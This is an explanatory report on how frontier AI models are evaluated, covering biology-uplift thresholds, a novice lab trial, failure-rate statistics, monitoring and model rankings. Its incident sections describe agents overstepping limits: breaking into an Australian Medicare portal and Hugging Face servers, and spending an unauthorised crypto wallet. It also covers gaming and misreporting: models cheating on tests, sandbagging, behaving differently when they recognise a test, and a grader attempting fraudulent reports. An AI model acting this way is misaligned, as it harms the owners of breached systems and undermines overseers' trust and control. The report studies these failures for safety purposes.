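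A numerical threshold doesn't remove the problem. Anthropic has another threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, and one sign it looks for is a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. In early November, METR, a research group that tests frontier models, estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, but Mowshowitz disagrees. The estimate is too close to 2, and too uncertain, to settle the disagreement.

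### What a threshold decides, and what safeguards do

The card has much less discussion of the lower biology threshold, CB-1. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether any model crosses it, and treats Mythos 5.1 as if it does. The required protections include filters that check conversations as they happen, rewards for people who report ways around those filters, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic rates the catastrophic risk with these protections in place as "low, but still not negligible".

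Although Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not cross CB-2, it then added wider restrictions than its thresholds required on biology research that could be used for good or harm. It did the same with a later model, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. So a reader who learns only that a model is "below the threshold" doesn't know how the company has restricted it.

The restrictions also explain how Anthropic can release a model to the public while limiting access to a less filtered version. Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter filters for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says these safeguards make it possible to offer Fable to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial research can apply for Mythos. Whether the model is safe enough therefore depends on the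 filters and the users. The company considers it acceptable for the public with the filters on, and for vetted laboratories with some of them relaxed.

This makes the filters as important as the capability tests, but filters work only where they are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the biology filters did not run on conversations with the company's contractors for eleven months, until April 2026. Nobody could have learned this from a model's biology scores. A model may also behave differently in use than it did in testing, which is a separate problem.

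### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The CB-1 risk model assumes that AI can help a beginner do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no experience of laboratory biology. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

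The participants came to a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks, ranging from measuring small volumes of liquid to producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

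The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks, which together resemble the work of making a virus in a laboratory. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed them, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent).

With so few successes, the result is very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

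Other results suggested a modest benefit from AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, but this is weaker evidence because random assignment doesn't ensure that the people who kept attending were similar in both groups. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis only after the trial, so its result is suggestive rather than firm evidence.

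It would be easy to report this as "AI doesn't help people make viruses", and it would be wrong.

 

The trial found no large effect, but it was too small to rule out a moderate one. It tested only beginners, so it didn't measure how much the same models would help a trained virologist. The models are also now old, since most came out before the summer of 2025 and GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks of the study. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

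Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials, which made the task easier than a real attempt would be. But they had only eight weeks, could study the subject only during sessions, and had little reason to be as determined as someone planning an attack, all of which made success less likely.

### Why can models beat experts on a test and barely help beginners?

Hong and colleagues chose AI models for their trial partly because the models had scored well on biology benchmarks, including the same virology questions on which Mythos 5.1 later beat the experts' average. Those scores don't conflict with the trial's results, because the benchmark measures whether a model can answer an expert's question, while the trial measured whether a beginner with a model could get something to work in a laboratory.

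Experts write the benchmark questions in precise technical language, but a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. In the DNA assembly task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. The AI group sent in its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. A year later, the people who tested Mythos 5.1 saw that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors.

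Some laboratory skills are also hard to put into words. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching somebody do it.

Another possibility is that the participants didn't use the models well. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image. But people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone probably wouldn't have helped. Better training in how to use AI might have helped, in which case a beginner more skilled with AI could do more than the trial showed.

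*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) gives a smaller example of the same gap. A model may be good at spotting errors that a tester has inserted into published laboratory instructions, but that is not direct evidence that it can help someone work out why a real experiment failed, when the instructions may be correct.

### From a test result to a risk

Suppose a harmful project has two steps that a person must complete. In this invented example, 20 percent of people who try without AI get through the first step, and 5 percent of those get through the second. With AI, 60 percent get through the first step, and still 5 percent of those get through the second.

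- Without AI: 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1 percent.
- With AI: 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03, or 3 percent.

A headline could truthfully say that the model tripled the chance of success, or that 97 percent of people with the model still fail. Neither version says how dangerous the model is. For that, one needs something like this:

Expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

An uplift study can help with the middle term. On average, the model adds 0.2 successes if ten people make the attempt and 20 if a thousand do. No test of the model will show whether a success would injure one person or kill thousands.

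Even the middle term depends on which steps are tested. If the model also raised the second step from 5 to 10 percent, overall success would be 6 percent, but a test of the first step alone would give the same result as before. This matters for the trial by Hong and colleagues, where the clearest sign of benefit was in growing cells and hardly anyone in either group finished the whole sequence. A real project would also have steps that the trial left out, such as obtaining materials.

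The calculation should also include safeguards. If filters stop the model from helping in nine out of ten attempts, and those people carry on without it, the overall success rate falls from 3 percent to 1.2 percent. If the filters are turned off, the rate returns to 3 percent, even though the model's test scores haven't changed.

Evidence about the number of attempts has to come from outside capability tests. Anthropic (2026) reported on misuse it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including biological misuse. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development. This suggests that some attempts do happen, and that the people to worry about aren't all beginners. But the company can count only what it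 notices on its own service, and some of the work it blocked may never have been meant to produce a weapon. The size of the harm is even harder to estimate, because it depends on things like how quickly health authorities respond.

### How much risk is acceptable?

Even if researchers agreed that a release would raise the yearly chance of a terrible attack from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, people could still disagree about whether to release the model. One person might think faster work on vaccines justifies the added risk, while another might think no company has the right to impose it on strangers. Better evidence can narrow disagreement about how much risk there is, but how much is acceptable is a question of values.

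System cards tend to mix estimates of risk with judgments about whether that risk is acceptable. CB-1 refers to a model that can "significantly" help, and Anthropic calls the remaining risk "low". Both words depend partly on facts about the model and partly on how much risk the company will accept. Companies would be clearer if they gave the estimate first, even a rough one, and then explained why they consider that level of risk tolerable.

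Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, arguing that skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. In August 2026 it reduced the blocks by about 85 percent because they were stopping too many harmless questions, but it still barred areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). A better filter can let through more harmless questions without letting through more harmful ones, but loosening a given filter usually lets through more of both. A company can't determine from a biology benchmark how strict its filter should be.

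A developer can choose to act when its tests merely fail to rule out a danger. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 states that the company released the model with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model gave dangerous help.

The argument for this is that leaving out necessary safeguards could do far more harm than adding unnecessary ones. Unnecessary safeguards waste researchers' time and may send some of them to a competitor. But people may die if the company leaves out safeguards it needed, and it can't take back advice the model has already given. Good evidence also takes a long time to produce. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it the following February, by which time developers had released newer models. A developer that waited for proof of danger would nearly always be acting on evidence about an older model.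 gentic.news adds that a threshold describing the final, catastrophic ability biases decisions towards "not crossed", and suggests setting warning levels before that point.

The obvious objection is that "we can't rule it out" could justify restricting any capable model, because no experiment can show that one will never help anybody do harm. The same is true of a chemistry textbook or a search engine. An anonymous biologist argues similarly in *Anthropic, Please Don't Ruin Bio* (2026) that all technology has good and harmful uses, so those who want restrictions should have to show that the balance is unusually bad in this case. Otherwise, the restrictions could grow with every new model, and legitimate biologists would bear the burden.

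Both sides have a point, and which argument is stronger probably depends on the measure. Precaution is easier to defend for a filter that the company can loosen within weeks than for a lasting ban on a whole field of questions. The biologist's standard is also flawed, because the people who must prove the danger may not be able to do so until after the harm.

Evaluators can make "rule out" usable by saying in advance how large an effect the tests have to exclude. The trial by Hong and colleagues had an upper bound of 2.62 on its main measure, so it would have cleared the mid-2025 models on that measure if the limit had been a tripling of beginners' success, but not if it had been a doubling. Choosing the limit is a value judgement, but once someone has made it, researchers can work out how many participants they need.

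## Will it behave in use as it did in the test?

Test results give only a rough idea of how a model will behave in use. They are weakest on rare and serious failures, which are the ones people most want to rule out. Bengio and colleagues write that performance in tests before release "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk", a problem they call the evaluation gap. Benchmark scores often overstate how useful a system will be because they leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. A model may also do something harmful in use that it never did in testing.

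Bengio and colleagues give three causes. Many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are supposed to, which is the problem of construct validity again. Good scores don't guarantee good behaviour with real users. And testers can't foresee every way a model might fail, because people use the same model for so many different purposes.

Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment as evidence that benchmark scores can mislead. Researchers retrained language models to sound warmer, which made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, but hardly changed their benchmark scores. Bengio and colleagues take this to imply that some harms appear only after release. But the researchers found these errors in an experiment, so a developer could have found them before release by testing for them. Their other example, from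 medicine, is more convincing. Models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

### Different users, connected tools and longer tasks

In a simple test, the tester gives the bare model a question and marks the answer. A business may instead run the model inside a scaffold, which is software that splits a job into steps, passes the model's output from each step to the next and connects the model to tools such as a web browser. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that a model's measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats.

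No standard correction, such as taking ten points off every score, would fix this, because a result in one format doesn't show how much the score will change in another. Some models were also about ten times as vulnerable as others to scaffolds that break up the structure of a question. The paper recommends testing every kind of set-up that developers and their customers intend to use. That would take a lot of testing, but if a regulator set a minimum safety score and tested only one format, a model could pass that would have failed in another.

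Real users also do things that testers didn't think of, and some users are hostile. Bengio and colleagues note that rephrasing a harmful request can get it past a model's safety training. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers inserted malicious prompts into generative AI tools at more than 90 organisations in 2025. Good testers imitate attackers, but attackers can keep trying after the testing ends.

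A model may also misbehave more often in use than in the test because the tasks are longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that a model that persists for a long time has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. If each step carries an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of an unwanted action, a ten-step test would go wrong about once in 1,000 runs, while a 1,000-step task would go wrong almost once in ten, even though the model is equally reliable at each step.

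OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model trained for long tasks and saw new kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had not captured. It paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added more monitoring before restoring limited use.

### How many failures can a clean test miss?

Suppose testers run a model 10,000 times and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that many clean runs in a row is:

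(1 − p)^10,000

This falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. With any higher failure rate, the testers would have had a better than 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. So 3 in 10,000 is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. (For any large number of clean trials, dividing 3 by that number gives nearly the same answer as the full calculation.)

At a million uses a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 means 300 failures a day. The true number could be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't distinguish between zero and 300.

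| Trials with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures per day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | about 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | about 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | about 3 |

A million uses a day is not many for a popular product. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. Three hundred failures a day would be a nuisance if they were bad recipes, but a disaster if they were deleted company databases.

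The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose testers write 100 prompts and run each one 100 times, for 10,000 trials. If some prompts always cause the failure and others never do, the repeats add no information, and the upper bound is closer to 3 in 100. Grading errors also affect the bound. A grader that misses half of all failures doubles it from 3 to 6 in 10,000.

Most importantly, the trials have to resemble real use, and no formula can correct for a mismatch. If a model behaves well in ten million runs without an internet connection, that is not evidence of how it will behave with one.

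Testers can partly get around the problem of rarity by creating the dangerous situation on purpose. The rate of failure in use depends on two things:

Failure rate in use = how often the situation arises × how often the model misbehaves in it

Suppose an agent encounters a locked website holding data it needs in one of every 100,000 uses, and breaks in one time in ten. That makes one break-in per million uses, so 10,000 ordinary trials would almost certainly include none. But if testers build such a website and run the agent against it 100 times, they should see about ten break-ins. They would learn that the agent has a serious problem, but they would still need data from real use to know how often it will occur.

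### When a model recognises the test

Staged tests can look staged, so a model may recognize that it is probably being tested. This is called evaluation awareness. According to Bengio and colleagues, it became more common during 2025 for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. They warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. In some experiments, models have also performed below their ability in evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging.

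Suppose a model recognises 80 percent of the 10,000 trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 2,000 trials show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. The upper bound on its failure rate in real use then rises from 3 in 10,000 to 15 in 10,000, or 1,500 failures a day at a million uses a day. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the testers know the 80 percent figure and that the model is no better at recognising the most dangerous scenarios than the rest. If it recognised all of the dangerous ones as tests, a clean result on them would be very weak evidence of how it would behave in real use.

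A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would in use, so testers need to know both how often a model recognises tests and whether it behaves differently when it does. To check for a change in behaviour, they can run more and less realistic versions of the same scenario and compare the results. A difference would be a warning sign, but finding none would be only mildly reassuring, since the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

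Awareness of being tested may also sometimes make a model look worse than it is, if it treats an artificial scenario as a game and does things it wouldn't do for a real user. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, warns that findings about models that lie or blackmail people are "easy to misread". Many of them come from experiments in which researchers deliberately gave a model conflicting instructions, threatened it with shutdown or offered it a chance to escape oversight. These experiments can show that a model is capable of such behaviour under pressure, but not how often a customer will see it.

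### OpenAI's agent incidents in 2026

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its AI agents did things nobody had authorised. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the earliest dates from January and the latest from 6 October, but most happened in May or June and came to light months later.

In one case, after a government website refused its request, an internal model found a way round the access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model OpenAI was testing found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used the money to complete its task. In both cases, the model's written reasoning included the question of whether this was ethical, but it went ahead anyway. The wallet incident happened on 26 June, and OpenAI discovered it in September.

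The best-documented case is the breach of an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. An internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age dates the breach to 19 June. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives 18 July, the date the prime minister used in September, but Information Age's later timeline is probably more reliable. The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information, and the deputy prime minister called the data "not particularly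 sensitive".

Testers had seen related behaviour. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* cites figures from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that OpenAI's Sol model attempted to cheat on 12.6 percent of its tests and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 7.8 percent. Even at the lower rate, the chance of seeing no cheating in 100 independent trials is about 1 in 3,000.

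But cheating on a test is different from breaking into a government website, and neither figure measures how often one leads to the other. OpenAI's own tests had also missed some of its long-running model's failures. It's unclear whether anyone had tested what the Medicare agent would do when a real website refused it access. It seems likely that evaluators knew about the general tendency but had not shown how models would act on it with real targets.

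In July, before the Medicare breach became public, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

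Several of these incidents happened during training or testing, which complicates the usual picture of a model that behaves well in the test and badly in use. The Medicare agent was internal and lacked the safeguards that public models normally have, so its behaviour is weak evidence about what a ChatGPT customer would see. It is much better evidence that a model can cause harm before a company has decided whether to release it, since a test on the live internet involves real websites and their owners.

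OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation. This was surely the right response to the break-ins, but it has probably made the tests less realistic. A model that has used only imitation websites in testing may behave differently on real ones, and it may also recognise the imitations more easily.

### Building tests from real use

One way to narrow the gap is to base tests on what people do with a model. OpenAI says that a test should reflect the mix and length of tasks in real use. It turned failures seen during internal use of its long-running model into new tests, and found that improving the model's results on those tests made it behave more safely in production. Most benchmarks lack this kind of comparison between a change in score and a change in behaviour outside the test, but the evidence here is OpenAI's own account of one model.

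Tests like these are good at showing whether a developer has fixed a known problem. They can't rule out unknown problems, because a developer has to learn about a failure before writing a test for it. They also go out of date as people find new uses for a model.

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes one method OpenAI has tried. A reasoning model uses users' reactions in conversations to identify when the AI did something wrong and what it did. This can uncover problems that nobody thought to test for, as long as the user notices them. It would be less useful for a case like the Medicare breach, because someone who asks for spending figures and gets them has little reason to complain about how the agent found them.

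### Monitoring after release

People in medicine have long accepted that testing must continue after a product goes on sale. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) points out that some side effects of drugs are nearly impossible to anticipate, especially when doctors prescribe a drug for a new purpose or to patients from groups under-represented in the trials. AI models have the same problem on a larger scale, because almost every use is in some sense outside what was tested.

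Monitoring an AI agent usually means having another model read the record of what the agent did and flag anything suspicious. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, a newsletter article, describes a system that reviewed tens of millions of runs by OpenAI's internal coding agents and flagged misbehaviour within 30 minutes. The system caught every incident that employees had reported, and some they had missed.

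Monitoring is valuable because it covers real use and shows how many runs the failures came from. If a monitor finds 30 confirmed failures in 10 million runs, the observed rate is 3 in a million, which would take an impractical number of ordinary tests to establish. If the monitor catches only half the failures, the true rate is 6 in a million. A company could estimate the share it catches by planting known failures in the records and counting how many the monitor finds, although planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones.

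OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page for software developers, acknowledges that the company's monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate activity. The monitor also doesn't check each action before the agent takes it. It can stop a conversation when it finds a problem, but by then the agent may already have sent an email or deleted a file.

The monitor is itself an AI model and can fail in the ways AI models do. In the hospital data case, the automated grader that assessed the agent's work didn't consistently treat the break-in as a problem. In the incident of 6 October, another automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation. Both were grading other models' work in training or testing rather than monitoring a released product, but a company that uses one model to monitor another still needs some way to check the monitor.

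Monitoring is also often incomplete. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all evaluation traffic and all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) only after incidents like these. Organisations that only use AI often monitor much less. According to figures cited in *The Watchtower Imperative*, fewer than half of organisations, and 9 percent of small firms, actively check their AI systems for accuracy, misuse and changes in performance over time. Only 9 percent of AI-based medical tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for surveillance after release. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, may have nothing to monitor.

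### Incident reports

Incident reports are the best evidence that a failure can happen in real use. After the Medicare breach, nobody can reasonably claim that agents hack government websites only in contrived experiments. Reports can also contain the details testers need to recreate a failure, such as what the agent was trying to do and what blocked it.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases from different sources in which agents clearly acted against the user's intentions. It rates each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. Twenty-five cases involved both.

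Such a collection can't provide a failure rate. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If the 19 published cases were the only serious failures in one billion runs, the rate would be about 1 in 50 million, and a test of 10,000 ordinary runs would have roughly a 1-in-5,000 chance of including one. But these are only the cases that OpenAI found, investigated and chose to publish, so the true rate could be much higher.

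For the same reason, a growing list of incidents doesn't show that models are getting worse. In September, OpenAI issued its first six reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The four reports it added in mid-October all covered incidents from June. The list grew because the company was looking harder at what had already happened. A company that never looked would have an empty list, and might seem safer than OpenAI to anyone who compared only the totals.

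Reports can also arrive too late to be much use to the people affected. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach internally by 12 August but didn't notify the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. According to Information Age, staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute.

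## Which model is best, and which country is ahead?

No model is best at everything, and the leading models' scores are often too close to rank them reliably. Comparisons between countries are somewhat more reliable. In most 2026 tests, the best American models were four to eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones, though a few public rankings showed almost no gap.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, performed very differently across comparisons. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see) in a ranking by the evaluation company Arena. It came third behind those two models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to the risk-analysis company RANE (2026). Moonshot also published results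 on 35 benchmarks it chose itself. K3 beat Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12, according to the blogger scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). A week after the release, British and American government testers found K3 well behind the best models at hacking. These results can all be right because each comparison measures something different.

### How a ranking is made

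The simplest ranking sorts models by their scores on one benchmark, but a similar benchmark may order them differently. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), includes two hacking benchmarks. On turning known software flaws into working attacks, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent, far ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 40.7 percent. On a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored higher, with 70.5 percent to Mythos Preview's 65.6 percent, although that gap is small enough to be chance.

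A composite index combines several benchmarks into one number. Artificial Analysis uses nine. CAISI borrows a method from school exams called item response theory, which gives every model an ability, θ, and every task a difficulty, δ:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results, which lets it compare models that didn't all take the same tests. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and V4 Pro scored 800 (CAISI, 2026). On a task where V4 Pro has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time.

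That figure is based on the assumption that one general ability determines performance on every kind of task. A model that is excellent at maths and poor at hacking gets a middling score that describes neither skill well.

On Arena, people see two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the one they prefer, and Arena turns these votes into a score for each model. Counterpoint Research reports front-end coding scores of 1,679 for K3 and 1,631 for Fable 5. If these scores follow the usual chess convention, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, K3 would win about 57 percent of votes against Fable 5. Votes are a sensible way to judge how a web page looks, but they are less useful for judging whether its code is secure, because most voters can't see that.

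### Weights and test settings

Anyone who builds an index must decide how much each ability counts. The table below shows the average scores of V4 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in each field of CAISI's May evaluation. CAISI doesn't rank models by simple averages like these, but they make the effect of the weights easy to see.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity (1 benchmark) | 46% | 32% |
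| Software engineering (2) | 69.5% | 59% |
| Natural sciences (2) | 81.5% | 82% |
| Abstract reasoning (1) | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics (3) | 93.7% | 96.3% |
| Average, with equal weight for each field | 70.7% | 63.1% |
| Average, with equal weight for each benchmark | 76.9% | 72.1% |

Opus leads V4 Pro by almost eight points if every field counts equally, but by fewer than five if every benchmark does, because three of the nine benchmarks are in maths. Someone who cared only about science and maths would put V4 Pro first. But if the other four fields are weighted equally, maths would have to make up about 80 percent of the index for V4 Pro to lead. A much smaller change in the weights would reverse the order of models with closer scores.

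Test settings can matter just as much. For its maths tests in July, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2. It found that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without the prompt. The five models in CAISI's comparison scored within four points of one another on each maths test, so the choice of prompt could move a model from near the top to the bottom.

Even the same model on the same benchmark can get a different score from one report to the next. CAISI's July report gives GLM-5.2 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, the test of turning software flaws into attacks. Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave it 24 percent, without mentioning the earlier figure. (UK AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute.)

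Both reports tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, to measure the most they could do. That is the right choice for that purpose, but a customer who gets the version with safeguards might rank the same models differently.

### Is a two-point lead real?

Suppose model A gets 82 percent on a test of 200 questions and model B gets 80 percent. If each model answered its own random sample of questions, the standard error of the difference (its typical size from chance alone) would be:

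√(0.82 × 0.18 / 200 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 200) ≈ 0.039, or 3.9 points

The 95 percent margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 7.7 points. Model A could be anywhere from almost 10 points ahead to 6 points behind, so the test hardly shows which model is better.

Usually both models answer the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise. The difference between their scores depends only on the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the two models' results were unrelated, there would be about 62 such questions out of the 200. Real models tend to miss the same questions, so there are fewer, and the margin of error shrinks.

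| Questions on which A and B disagree | A right, B wrong | B right, A wrong | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 33 | 29 | 7.7 points |
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 4.4 points |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 3.1 points |

The lead is two points in every row, and the margin of error is always larger. No pattern of answers could make a two-point lead on 200 questions convincing by the usual 95 percent standard. The best case for A is that the models disagree on just four questions and A gets all four right. But if two equally good models disagreed on four questions, one of them would get all four right one time in eight.

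To confirm a two-point lead, a tester would need about 3,000 questions if the models answer separate samples, or a little under 1,000 if they answer the same questions and disagree on one in ten. The second method requires each model's answer to each question, so someone who has only the totals from two press releases can't use it.

In CAISI's July figures, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent on GPQA Diamond, the 198-question science test, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9, a difference of one question. CAISI prints "± 2.0" beside both scores, but this is one standard error, so the 95 percent margin on each is nearly twice as wide. The margin accounts only for chance in which questions are on the test. A badly chosen prompt, or a test that doesn't measure what it is meant to, can mislead by much more.

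### What the public record of scores leaves out

*Evaluation Cards*, the June 2026 study whose interviews were discussed earlier, is also the largest check on whether published scores can support comparisons like these. Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They used 52 papers on evaluation practice to list what a good report should contain, then checked the results with four "signals".

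| Signal | What it checks | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record includes the basic settings needed to repeat the test | 96.5% of results lacked at least one |
| Completeness | How much of a 28-item description of the benchmark and its results is filled in | The median benchmark had 10.7% |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or someone else reported the score | 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs came from one party |
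| Comparability | Whether scores from different testers or set-ups agree | 51.9% of groups with several organisations differed by more than 5% |

Simple settings are missing most often. The maximum length of the model's answer was missing from 95.6 percent of results, and the "temperature", which controls how random the answers are, was missing from 93.9 percent. No result for an AI agent included the test plan and the limits on the agent's work. Developers' reports were the least informative. On 180 pairs that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the developers gave none of the basic settings, while the outsiders gave 16.6 percent of them on average.

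When a setting is missing, readers usually can't tell whether two scores come from comparable tests. The CAISI prompt shows why this matters. A score with a missing setting can still be correct, and some of these settings may be published somewhere the study's software didn't look.

The 98.2 percent figure refers to scores that only one party reported, often someone other than the developer. On safety benchmarks, only 0.8 percent of results came from the developer alone, compared with 15.1 percent on benchmarks for agents.

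The 51.9 percent figure is less solid than it sounds, because it represents 94 of only 181 groups and uses the same 5 percent threshold for every test, however short. On one of CAISI's maths benchmarks, which has 30 questions, a difference of two correct answers is enough to cross that threshold. Among all the pairs that more than one party had reported, only 7.2 percent showed a divergence. The 51.9 percent figure covers only the groups in which several organisations' scores could be compared, so it is more relevant to rankings, but it doesn't show that half of all published scores are unreliable. Developers' and outsiders' GPQA scores agreed closely, as described earlier, which also suggests that the problem varies a lot by test.

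The paper's abstract and body give different counts of results (101,843 and 101,955) and of interviews. The paper labels 12 individual interviewees, so the body's interview count is probably correct.

The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* turns the signals into steps for checking a claim about a model. The reader looks up the model and checks how many of its results are fully documented (14 of 39 in the guide's example), then who reported the results in each category and which risks anyone has tested. Where no outsider has tested a category, the guide advises policymakers to look for confirmation before relying on the numbers. It also advises them to cite the date of the data and not to treat a blank entry as a low score.

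By this standard, a minister can responsibly say that a database held no safety results for a model on a given date, but can't use the database to claim that the model ranks first. That seems right, though it won't satisfy someone who has to choose a model soon. They would probably do better to use the guide to rule out comparisons that mix different set-ups, then test the remaining models on their own work.

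In the paper, completeness measures how much of the documentation is filled in, whereas the guide describes it as a check on whether testers covered the relevant risks. A benchmark could have perfect documentation and still miss the risk a policymaker cares about, so it is important to check separately which risks were tested.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Government institutes and independent researchers have tried to measure the gap between American and Chinese models. CAISI and UK AISI run their own tests. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies a version of that index to hacking. Many of these comparisons concern open-weight models. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, while the leading American companies mostly keep their best models closed.

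| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with leading US models, five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with US models, overall | About 6 months |
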